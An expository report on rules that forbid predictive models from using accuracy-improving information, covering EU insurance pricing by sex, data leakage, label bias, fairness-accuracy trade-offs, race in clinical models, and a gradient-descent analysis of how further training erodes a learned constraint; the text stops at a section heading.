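# When a rule forbids information that would make a model more accurate

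## What it means to forbid information that helps

A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as the cost of a driver's accidents next year, from information already recorded, such as the driver's age and car. Its makers normally train it to be as accurate as they can, but some rules forbid it to use information that would make it more accurate. Training that rewards accuracy then also rewards breaking the rule. The forbidden information might be a person's sex, a private medical file, or an entry that won't have been made by the time the prediction is due.

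Car insurance in the European Union is a clear example. Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023) studied cover for broken car glass in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*. In their data, men claimed about 1.25 times as often as women, although all the drivers had bought the same mileage package, which should remove some of the difference in how much the two sexes drive. Sex ranked among the most important variables when they included it in their models. The pattern also appears outside glass cover. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025) tested models on two other sets of motor policies, one of 100,000 and one of 17,001, and the model with every variable, including sex, had the lowest prediction error on both.

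EU law nevertheless forbids insurers to price by sex. A 2004 directive bans differences in individuals' premiums that result from using sex in the calculation. At first, governments could exempt kinds of insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption, with effect from 21 December 2012, in a case started by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. According to the judgment (reprinted in the Spanish blog post *IGUALDAD DE GENERO Y SEGUROS DE COCHE*, 2013), the Council, the body of national ministers, objected that men and women may carry different risks, so their situations may not be comparable. The judges answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the directive, which was equal premiums. Their answer does not depend on the statistics being wrong. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics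 as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, sees the ruling as a break with the older view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports.

A *norm*, in this report, is a rule that forbids a model to use or reveal certain information, on moral, legal or methodological grounds. Before a norm can be used in training, someone has to turn it into a *constraint*, a measurable condition that the model must meet, and there is usually more than one way to do this. For the insurance norm, Boonen and colleagues consider (among others) leaving sex out of the inputs, requiring the same average premium for men and women, and requiring that a driver's premium would stay the same if the driver were of the other sex. A model can meet one of these constraints and fail another, as when their model without sex as an input still charged men and women different average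 premiums.

The *accuracy reward*, meaning whatever in training favours a model for predicting better, works against the constraint. The *accuracy loss* from a norm is how much less accurate a model that obeys it is than the best model that ignores it. This loss varies a good deal from case to case.

### Three kinds of norm

The insurance norm forbids using information that is true and useful. An insurer who broke it would predict claims more accurately, for new customers as well as existing ones, and the law requires the insurer to give up that accuracy. A rule against using someone's private records is often of this kind too. These are moral or legal norms, and more data on claims could not refute them, because they don't depend on the information being false or useless.

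A leakage norm, by contrast, forbids information because it will be missing when people use the model. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats Kaufman and colleagues' definition of leakage as information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. For example, the software company Epic released a model to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors typically prescribe after diagnosing sepsis. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, lists this as an error that inflated the model's measured performance.

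Obeying a leakage norm lowers a model's test score without making the model less useful at the bedside. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives an even starker example, a model that learns from handwritten notes when it is meant to spare people the work of writing them. It scores well in testing, but nobody can deploy it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) stresses that whether a given entry leaks depends on the moment of prediction, the population and the intended use. The antibiotic record, for example, would be a fair input for a model that estimates, after the diagnosis, how long the patient will stay.

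The remaining kind, a label norm, is the least intuitive. It forbids information that predicts a flawed label, where the label is the recorded outcome that the model trains on. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses the risk scores that American judges consult when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. Judges care about future crime, but the data record future arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one, the first will probably be arrested more often in future. But heavier policing means that fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests, so the first person has probably offended less and, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, will probably continue to offend less. Adding neighbourhood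 to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but makes its predictions of crime worse, because it raises the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

Their theorem makes this exact. Let $Y$ be crime, $X$ the inputs that the model has anyway, $Z$ the neighbourhood, and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ the best prediction of *arrest* from $X$ and $Z$ together. Let $G$ be the amount by which adding $Z$ lowers the mean squared error on arrests. Then

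$$\text{change in squared error on crime} = G - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X)\big].$$

The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same $X$, those with a higher predicted risk of arrest also commit more crime. If they don't, the term is zero or negative, and the error on crime rises by at least as much as the error on arrests fell, with the two changes equal when the term is zero.

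Nobody observes $Y$, so although Zanger-Tishler and colleagues fitted models to 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, with real rearrests, they had to simulate the offences. Leaving out neighbourhood helps only under some assumptions about how it relates to crime, and does harm where neighbourhood strongly predicts offending. If the label differs from the truth only by random, independent noise, more information generally helps.

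One rule can have several grounds. Someone might ban neighbourhood from a bail score because using it is unfair to residents, or because it tracks police patrols more than crime. Better data on offending could undermine the claim about patrols without affecting the objection about fairness.

### Inputs, estimates and decisions

A norm can also apply at different points in a model's use. For an insurer, it can apply to the input columns, the model's estimate of risk, or the premium the customer pays.

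Many EU insurers apply the norm to the inputs and do not even collect data on sex, according to Boonen and colleagues. The law does not require this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that the directive prohibits a result, a difference in what individuals pay or receive because of sex. Insurers may collect the information and use it internally, for instance to work out how much money they must hold against future claims. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) treats sex as a variable to study for an internal technical tariff and to leave out of any commercial product.

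There is a common method for moving from such an estimate to a lawful price, which Moriah and colleagues describe. The insurer trains the model with sex included, computes for each customer the price as a man and the price as a woman, and charges the weighted average. Suppose the model puts a man's expected claims at €120 and an otherwise identical woman's at €100, and six customers in ten are men. Both pay €112. (Neither this method nor deleting the column deals with permitted inputs, such as the power of the car, that carry some of the same information.)

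A norm on the estimate itself would go further than either, forbidding the insurer to compute the €120 and the €100 at all, even for a file that no customer sees. A norm for a chatbot could likewise target the private records in its training data, whatever its parameters have retained of them, or the answer it prints. An outsider can check the printed answer fairly easily, but checking what a model has worked out internally is much harder, so anyone who proposes a norm at that level needs a reason for it.

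### Can a moral reason bear on a belief?

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) defend *moral encroachment* for the predictions of AI systems. On this view, moral considerations can affect a belief's epistemic status: whether it is justified, whether it amounts to knowledge, and whether one ought to hold it. In a popular version, the evidence a belief needs depends on the moral stakes, so a belief that could seriously wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one.

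Ma and Valton also discuss a related claim from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it or hears of it. Basu and Schroeder argue that we owe apologies only to people we have wronged, and that we seem to owe one for a prejudiced belief even if we kept it to ourselves. Ma and Valton think such arguments depend on intuition, and their own intuitions differ. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, gave an 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one. One of the two authors finds it very plausible that the score would have wronged Borden even if nobody had known of it or used it, and the other does not.

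Their opponents, known as purists or intellectualists, hold that only considerations bearing on truth count for or against a belief. On this view, the claims data determine whether the insurer's estimate is good, and morality and law apply to how the insurer uses it. Ma and Valton do not try to rebut this view. EU insurance law fits purism, since it lets the insurer keep the estimate and regulates the price, though lawmakers can have practical reasons for regulating only the price.

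The purist also seems to have an easier time with statistics. A higher bar makes sense for a flat belief, such as "this man will crash", but it is less clear what it does to a probability. Ma and Valton suggest that a system should need more or better tests before it is confident in a 75% chance of cancer than in a 75% chance of flu. This calls for more evidence, whereas the norm on sex requires an insurer to set aside evidence it already has. Threshold encroachment does not obviously lead to that requirement.

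Another objection denies that there is a purely evidential estimate to protect. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that values enter machine learning through inference itself, not only through the data and the decisions. No finite set of data singles out one conclusion, so designers must add assumptions, and they will probably have to appeal to social purposes to justify them. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg finds parts of this argument hasty, because designers also have reasons to do with truth for choosing their algorithms, but he agrees that value judgements enter when designers put those reasons into practice. Even if Johnson is right, it does not follow that any particular fact should be left out.

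One can also object to the practice without making any claim about belief. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor that reads out the label. The predictor seems perfectly fair, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical fairness criteria he examines. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, while a real risk score comes from data about other people, and that judging someone by other people's data conflicts with a claim to be treated as an individual. They take no position on how strong a probabilistic belief should be, so on their account a careful young man can accept the statistic about men and still resent paying for it.

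The dispute matters for training because it changes what counts as satisfying a norm. If norms govern only action, engineers can let the estimate become as accurate as the data allow and restrict only the output. If some norms also govern belief, engineers have to keep the estimate itself less accurate than the data would support.

### How training rewards accuracy

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For insurance claims it might be the average squared gap between predicted and actual cost. An ordinary loss contains no term for what is off limits, so if sex reduces the error, using sex reduces the loss. Engineers can add such a term. One neural network that Boonen and colleagues trained has the loss

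$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(Y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f'(x_i')\big)^2,$$

where $Y_i$ is the driver's actual claims cost, $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for the driver and $f'(x_i')$ the prediction for a counterpart of the other sex. The first sum is the accuracy reward. The second is the constraint in the form of a charge, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is.

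*Gradient descent* is the usual way of making the loss smaller. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which engineers write together as $\theta$. At each step a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Training repeats this a great many times.

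*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller or newer set of data. An insurer might fine-tune last year's model on this year's claims, and a company might fine-tune a general language model on its own documents. The training steps are the same as before, but they start from parameters that encode what the model has already learned, including any norm.

*Reinforcement learning* can train a model without giving it correct answers to copy. The model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures only accuracy, a correct answer that used forbidden information scores as high as a correct answer that didn't.

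Engineers often add a *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) to stop the model from drifting too far in pursuit of the score. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before this training, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving its distribution of answers away from the old one. Training then maximises

$$E[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

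where $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Answers that the reference model almost never gave, and the new model gives often, add most to it. The formula does not single out forbidden answers. It charges for distance from the old behaviour, good or bad.

If an insurer deletes the column for sex from its data, later training can't use that column. A norm that a model has *learned* is less secure, because it exists only in the parameters, which further training changes. Violations might stay rare, rise temporarily, or rise and stay high. *Erosion* is a lasting rise in violations during training that takes place after the model has learned the norm. Does further training for accuracy erode learned norms?

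## How much accuracy a norm costs

The size of the accuracy loss from obeying a norm matters because training for accuracy does little to push a model toward breaking the norm if that would barely improve its accuracy. A fair measurement of the loss compares the best model that ignores the norm with the best one that obeys it. If someone trains the obedient model badly, the norm will seem to reduce accuracy more than it does.

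Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out what the cost depends on when a model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whom to hire. They define it as

$$F(\tau) = R(f^*_\tau) - R(f^*_0),$$

where $\tau$ is the degree of fairness that the constraint demands, $R$ is the error, $f^*_\tau$ is the most accurate model that reaches $\tau$, and $f^*_0$ is the most accurate model with no constraint at all. Any model that meets a strict constraint also meets a looser one, so the cost can't fall as the constraint tightens. It can stay at zero for a while, though, because the most accurate model may already treat the groups fairly evenly. If fairness means a small difference between two groups' selection rates, the curve is also convex: each further step towards equality costs at least as much as the one before. (The slope of the curve is the constraint's shadow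 price.)

### When the cost is zero and when it is large

Take an employer who must hire men and women at similar rates. Two probabilities matter for an applicant with record $x$: the chance $\eta(x)$ that the applicant would do the job well, and the chance $\bar\eta(x)$ that the applicant is a man. Without the norm, the best rule is to hire whenever $\eta(x)$ is above some bar $c$, which is one half if both kinds of mistake matter equally. Menon and Williamson show that with the norm, the best rule moves the bar from person to person:

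$$\text{hire if}\quad \eta(x) > c + \lambda\,\big(\bar\eta(x) - \bar c\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $\bar c$ is a reference level for the second probability. If men would otherwise get more of the jobs, $\lambda$ is positive, and the bar rises for applicants who are probably men and falls for those who are probably women. One can then write the cost as

$$F = E\big[\,|\eta(X) - c|\cdot|f^*_\tau(X) - f^*_0(X)|\,\big].$$

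For each applicant, this multiplies the change in the chance of being hired by the applicant's distance from the old bar. With $c$ at one half, the result is half the rise in the ordinary error rate. The loss of accuracy is almost zero when a borderline decision changes and large when a clear one does. The norm therefore reduces accuracy slightly if the records that predict a good worker are weakly related to sex, and by a lot if they also predict that the applicant is a man.

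Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and take a test. Among both men and women, 90% of those who pass would do the job well, as would 10% of those who fail. Hiring everyone who passes and no one else gives a wrong decision for 10% of applicants. The norm requires exactly equal hiring rates for men and women.

| Who passes | Error without the norm | Error with the norm, if the employer may use sex | Error with the norm, if the employer may not use sex |
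|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 70 men, 30 women | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 100 men, no women | 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, the most accurate rule already hires men and women at equal rates, so the norm doesn't reduce accuracy. In the bottom row, the test result and the applicant's sex coincide, so equal rates make the employer's decisions no more accurate than a coin toss. In the middle row, an employer who may use sex has to change 40 decisions, for instance by hiring 40 women who failed. Each change lowers the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 10%, which adds 32 expected errors among 200 people and lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. An employer who may not use sex can't single out those 40 women. The hiring rates are then equal only if people who pass are no more likely to be hired than people who fail. This lowers accuracy by 40 points instead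 of 16, so a norm on inputs can greatly increase the accuracy lost to a norm on outcomes.

Real data show the same effect, but it is smaller. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) estimated the best possible classifier for three public datasets by generating a million artificial records from each and dividing them into 256 cells of similar people. Most single rules about group fairness lowered accuracy only slightly, even when they had to hold exactly. Pairs of rules lowered it more. Under one strict pair, which required equal accuracy and equal false positive rates for both groups, withholding the sensitive attribute lowered accuracy by a further 3% on the Adult dataset and 10% on the Law dataset.

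A norm that only bans an input, like the rule on sex in car insurance, has a simpler cost. If $X$ is what the model may use and $Z$ is what it may not, the increase in mean squared error is

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X, Z]\,\big|\,X\big)\big],$$

which measures how much the best prediction would still vary with $Z$ among people who look the same on $X$. It is zero if $Z$ is irrelevant, and also if the permitted inputs already carry everything useful in it. In the earlier insurance example, the model expected €120 in claims from a man and €100 from an otherwise identical woman, and everyone paid €112. That adds $0.6 \times 8^2 + 0.4 \times 12^2 = 96$ to the squared error. Claims are mostly luck, and if they had a standard deviation of €500, the squared error would be around 250,000 to begin with. The norm would raise it by about 0.04%, while each woman paid €12 a year more than her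 expected claims.

### Clinical models with and without race

Researchers have directly measured this loss of accuracy in medicine, where developers removed race from several risk models. The best-known case is kidney function. Doctors usually use creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation adjusted the estimate for Black patients, and its developers published a version without race in 2021. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, compared both equations with directly measured filtration rates in 1,167 English adults with moderate kidney disease. The older equation came within 30% of the measured rate for 90.2% of patients, and the race-free one for 88.0%. For equations that also used a second blood marker, cystatin C, the figure was 94.9% both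 with and without race.

Dropping race was associated with a loss of about two percentage points of accuracy when creatinine was used alone, and with no loss once a better permitted measurement, cystatin C, was available. Avoiding the loss costs money, since a cystatin C test is about £3.80 and a creatinine test about £0.43.

The choice of accuracy measure matters as well. In the English study, the older equation's estimates were on average 2.5 ml per minute too low, while the race-free equation had almost no average error. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (2026) found a smaller error with the older equation among 3,838 people. Its estimates ran 10.4% too high, compared with 12.1% for the race-free equation. Both results make sense if the race-free equation gives most patients somewhat higher estimates, which would reduce the error where the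 older equation's estimates are too low and increase it where they are already too high.

Only 60 of the English patients were Black, so the study provides little evidence about the people the adjustment applied to. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, has more data on them. Estimates from creatinine equations were within 30% of the measured rate for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others. In the studies that added cystatin C, the figure for Black participants was 88.1%. These numbers pool several equations and don't isolate the effect of race, but they suggest that adding cystatin C improves estimates for Black patients too.

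Other models performed about as well after race was removed. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The calculator used to give Black and Hispanic women estimates 15–18% lower than those for white women. Its 2021 version replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well. The American Heart Association's PREVENT model for heart disease likewise replaced race with biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation, and performed comparably to the earlier model.

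In these cases, the permitted inputs seem to have supplied most of the information race had contributed. The 2026 paper *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* allows a rough check. Over three years, 35.9% of the Black patients and 20.7% of the white patients had a cardiovascular event, a gap of 15 percentage points. Removing race while keeping the model's other inputs would lower the prediction for a Black patient at average risk by only about 3 points. The model's developers still kept race, because the error from removing it would affect the group with the most heart disease.

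Forbidding a variable can also leave a model's accuracy unchanged because the variable hardly varies. *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool* reports that the tool, which is for a kidney disease, ranked Thai patients about equally well with race (a score of 0.753, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and without it (0.754). Race probably differed too little within the Thai cohort to predict anything, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the tool would lose without race in a mixed population.

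### Do fairness and accuracy always conflict?

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani looked for a conflict between fairness and accuracy in four settings where a programme could help only some of the people who needed it. In one, Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and an American website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

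They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. They required equal recall, so the programme had to reach the same share of those in need in each group. The unadjusted models were far from meeting this requirement. In Kansas, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador, the gap between pupils who were old for their school year and the rest reached 250%.

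To close the gap, Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen so that recall was equal and the total number of places stayed the same. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, and no change was statistically significant.

They suggest, without testing it, that scarcity explains the result. With only 500 places, the people just above and just below the cut-off are all at high risk, so swapping some for others loses little accuracy. This agrees with Menon and Williamson's formula, in which changes near the cut-off reduce accuracy only slightly. By the same reasoning, the loss should be larger in programmes with more places, or where the data predict much less accurately for one group than for the other.

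Fairness and accuracy can conflict, but they don't always. In theory, a fairness constraint can never make the best possible model more accurate at predicting the recorded label, but it can leave the model's accuracy unchanged. The measurements suggest that the loss is often very small. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also found that the loss was often small on standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending.

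But the evidence that fairness requires little loss of accuracy is also limited, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall by using group membership to set the cut-offs. A norm that forbade the programme to use race in decisions would rule out their method. The hiring example and the results of Lazri and colleagues both suggest that equal outcomes would then require a greater loss of accuracy.

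### What a small average can hide

American doctors can use a model that predicts a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer to decide how often to screen her and whether to add further imaging. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, removed race and ethnicity from the model and compared the two versions on data from 931,186 women. The AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a woman who develops the cancer a higher score than a woman who doesn't, fell from 0.682 to 0.677. By that measure alone, a norm against using race and ethnicity seems to reduce accuracy very little.

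Removing race made the model much less accurate for Black women. Among those with annual screening, the version without race predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred. The original model classed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as at intermediate or high risk, while the new version classed only 47.5% of them that way. For Asian women, the new version predicted 28% more cancers than occurred.

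The AUC barely reflected any of this. Black women accounted for only 9% of the annual screenings, so their results had little effect on the overall figure. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Among Black women, the version without race ordered the scores as well as before (0.653 with race, 0.656 without), but its scores were too low for the group as a whole.

People can still disagree about how bad the change is. The original model put 58.5% of all Black women in the two upper risk classes, compared with 24.1% for the version without race, but more screening also means more false alarms and needless biopsies. Assessing the change requires figures for each group, because the overall AUC does not show this difference.

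Some losses don't show up in the policy results either. Kansas had 500 places, so every place that the new cut-offs gave to one group came from another, and some of the people who lost places would have gone back to jail. Precision stays the same in such a swap, even though the person left out is worse off.

A constraint on groups can also make a classifier treat similar people very differently. When Lazri and colleagues required equal accuracy for two groups, their best classifier gave some people with nearly identical records drastically different scores. Requiring similar scores for similar people removed these differences, but combining that requirement with a group constraint could reduce accuracy considerably, especially if the classifier could not use the sensitive attribute.

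### When the cost is only apparent

All of these figures compare predictions with a recorded outcome. If the record is biased, as arrests are when the aim is to predict crime, the measured loss of accuracy may not be real.

In the hiring example, suppose that 50 men and 50 women pass the test, and that managers wrongly record half of the good women as poor workers. The employer trains a model on those records. A model that may use sex learns to select only the men who passed, because a woman who passed has just a 45% chance of a good record. Its decisions differ from the records for 17.5% of applicants. A model that may not use sex selects everyone who passed, and its decisions differ from the records for 20%, so the norm lowers accuracy as measured by the records by 2.5 percentage points. Measured against how applicants would actually do the job, the model that uses sex is wrong about 30%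 of them, and the model that doesn't is wrong about roughly 10%.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose theorem on arrests and crime covers such cases, also give a simpler test for models that are linear in the disputed input. Under this test, the input should be left out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the recorded label in one direction and to the truth in the opposite direction. Researchers can check the relationship with the label in the data, but they usually have to assume the direction of the relationship with the truth.

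Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with labels they trust and adding the bias themselves. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) does this for university admissions. In one experiment with an added racial bias, models that could use everything in an application reproduced the bias. Restricting models to a rubric, a set of explicit criteria, prevented this and improved their choices, as measured by the original admissions scores of the classes they admitted.

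The restriction did not protect against every bias. When the added bias favoured traits that are more common among men, the rubric models' classes got worse as the bias grew, and eventually became worse than those of the unrestricted models. Presumably some of the favoured traits were in the rubric, so banning everything outside it couldn't help.

It is often hard to tell from real records whether leaving out information makes predictions better or worse. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to train models to predict the hospital's admission decisions. Accuracy was 0.768 with or without race as an input, but including race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 points for white patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black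 patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. We can't tell from the admission records why the rates were lower for Black and Hispanic patients. If doctors admitted them too rarely, a model that used race would repeat the mistake, and leaving race out would bring the predictions closer to what patients needed. If their illness was milder in ways the other inputs missed, leaving race out would make the predictions worse.

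This doubt applies much less to the breast cancer study, because its label was a cancer diagnosis within a set time after a mammogram rather than a decision about who deserved care. So the missed risk among Black women probably reflects a real loss of accuracy.

Biased labels don't reduce the pressure on a model to break the norm during training, because the loss compares predictions with the recorded labels. In the hiring example, using sex still raises the model's accuracy against those labels by 2.5 points, even though its decisions become three times as likely to be wrong.

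## What a gradient step does to a binding constraint

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope of the loss at the model's current parameters. Whether further training makes a model break a norm it now obeys therefore depends on that slope, not on the difference in accuracy between finished models that do and don't obey the norm.

### Where the gradient points at the best obedient model

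Write the norm as a constraint $C(\theta) \le 0$, where $C$ measures how much the model uses the forbidden information. Suppose engineers have made the model as accurate as the constraint allows, and call its parameters $\theta^*$. If some small change to $\theta^*$ lowered the loss $L$ without raising $C$, a more accurate obedient model would exist, which contradicts the assumption. So every small change that lowers the loss also raises $C$. For smooth functions, this requires the two gradients to lie on one line and point in opposite directions:

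$$\nabla L(\theta^*) = -\lambda\,\nabla C(\theta^*), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, lists this equation among the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum. $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Economists call it the shadow price because, as *Duality in Optimization* (2026) explains, it measures how much loosening the binding constraint would improve the objective. If $p(u)$ is the lowest loss available under the looser limit $C \le u$, then $\lambda = -p'(0)$. At a shadow price of 0.32, loosening the limit by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0032.

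Now suppose training continues on $L$ alone. When the steps are small, gradient descent closely follows the path

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, describe the fine-tuning of language models this way and point out that such a path can leave the region the constraint allows. At $\theta^*$ the chain rule gives the speed:

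$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \nabla C \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla C \cdot \lambda \nabla C = \lambda\,\|\nabla C\|^2.$$

$C$ rises from the first step whenever the shadow price $\lambda$ is positive, while the loss falls at the rate $\lambda^2\|\nabla C\|^2$. The whole step runs along $\nabla C$ because the model has already learned everything that would improve it within the norm, and can lower the loss further only by breaking the norm.

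Entesari and Fazlyab also derive the smallest correction to a training step that keeps a constraint satisfied. The correction subtracts a multiple of $\nabla C$. At $\theta^*$, their formula makes that multiple exactly $\lambda$, so the shadow price is also the strength of the correction that would hold the model in place.

### A regression with one forbidden input

Take an outcome that depends on two inputs,

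$$y = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where each input has mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the noise is independent of both. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the mean squared error. A norm forbids $x_2$, so an obedient model has $w_2 = 0$.

The best model that obeys the rule puts a weight of $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$ on $x_1$. The extra 0.3 is there because $x_1$ partly predicts $x_2$. The part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict has a variance of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and leaving it out raises the mean squared error by $0.5^2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$.

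The slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_1 - 1) + 0.6\,(w_2 - 0.5), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 0.6\,(w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 0.5).$$

At the obedient model, the first is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$ and the second is $0.18 - 0.5 = -0.32$. Let $C$ be the weight on $x_2$. (The norm forbids negative weights too, but these data push it up.) Then $\nabla C = (0, 1)$ and the shadow price is 0.32. If training drops the constraint, the weight on $x_2$ starts to rise at 0.32 per unit of $t$.

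The loss is quadratic, so the rest of the path has an exact formula:

$$w_2(t) = 0.5 - 0.1\,e^{-1.6t} - 0.4\,e^{-0.4t}.$$

| $t$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Mean squared error above the unconstrained optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

With a step size of 0.01, $t = 1$ is 100 steps. By then the model has regained 63% of the accuracy it lost to the norm, with less than half of its final forbidden weight. The weight rises more slowly as it approaches 0.5, the unconstrained optimum, and stops there. More training on the same data won't raise or lower it.

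### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes the model is at its constrained optimum. If training stopped before that point, the gradient also reflects what the model has not yet learned, which can raise or lower $C$. In the regression, a model with both weights at zero gains weight on $x_2$ at a rate of 1.1, more than three times the shadow price, because $x_2$ also predicts part of what $x_1$ contributes. A model that starts with a weight of 2 on $x_1$ at first acquires a small negative weight on $x_2$, which offsets some of the excess weight on $x_1$.

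Both functions also have to be smooth near $\theta^*$, and $\nabla C$ can't be zero there. If an engineer measures violations by $w_2^2$, the gradient of that measure is zero at $w_2 = 0$, so no finite $\lambda$ satisfies the equation. The weight on $x_2$ grows as before, but the measured violation is at first only about $0.1t^2$ and could easily look harmless in an early check.

Many optimisers rescale the gradient for each parameter separately. This changes how fast $C$ first rises, but $C$ still rises as long as the scaling factors are positive.

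Finally, the forbidden information has to improve the model's predictions. If $x_2$ has coefficient $b$ (taken as positive) and its correlation with $x_1$ is $\rho$, the shadow price is $b(1 - \rho^2)$. This is zero if $x_2$ has no effect of its own, or if $x_1$ determines $x_2$ completely. The gradient of the loss at the model that satisfies the constraint is then also zero, so there is no first-order pull towards a violation. Random variation between batches of training data may still move the weight a little, but in no preferred direction.

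The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is also zero when the model stays strictly within the limit, which Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows where this happens for the Adult income dataset. Its classifiers had to keep the covariance between a person's sex and the classifier's score below a chosen limit. As the limit was loosened, the constraint stopped binding at about 0.175. At a limit of 0.2, removing the constraint would not change the best model.

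The same paper proves that a small change in a binding limit can alter the fitted classifier and its loss without changing the decision for any individual, because the scores move too little for anyone to cross the cut-off. Someone who monitors only decisions could therefore miss the start of an erosion that is already visible in the scores.

The argument doesn't require the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, because it concerns only the immediate surroundings of $\theta^*$. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) used images of handwritten digits to test whether multipliers are meaningful in a neural network, where engineers find optima only approximately. Their network had to classify every image correctly by a set margin, so each image had its own constraints and multipliers, and a second network learned to predict the multipliers. They then added the constraints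 for images that neither network had seen and solved the problem again. The higher the predicted multipliers of the added images, the worse the objective became, while sets of random images all had about the same effect. A clear zero had low multipliers, while a seven that looked like a one had a high multiplier. Their objective was the size of the network's parameters rather than its accuracy, and they added constraints instead of removing them. The experiment supports using multipliers in a neural network to measure how much a constraint worsens the objective, but it doesn't measure how fast a norm erodes.

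### Penalties of fixed strength

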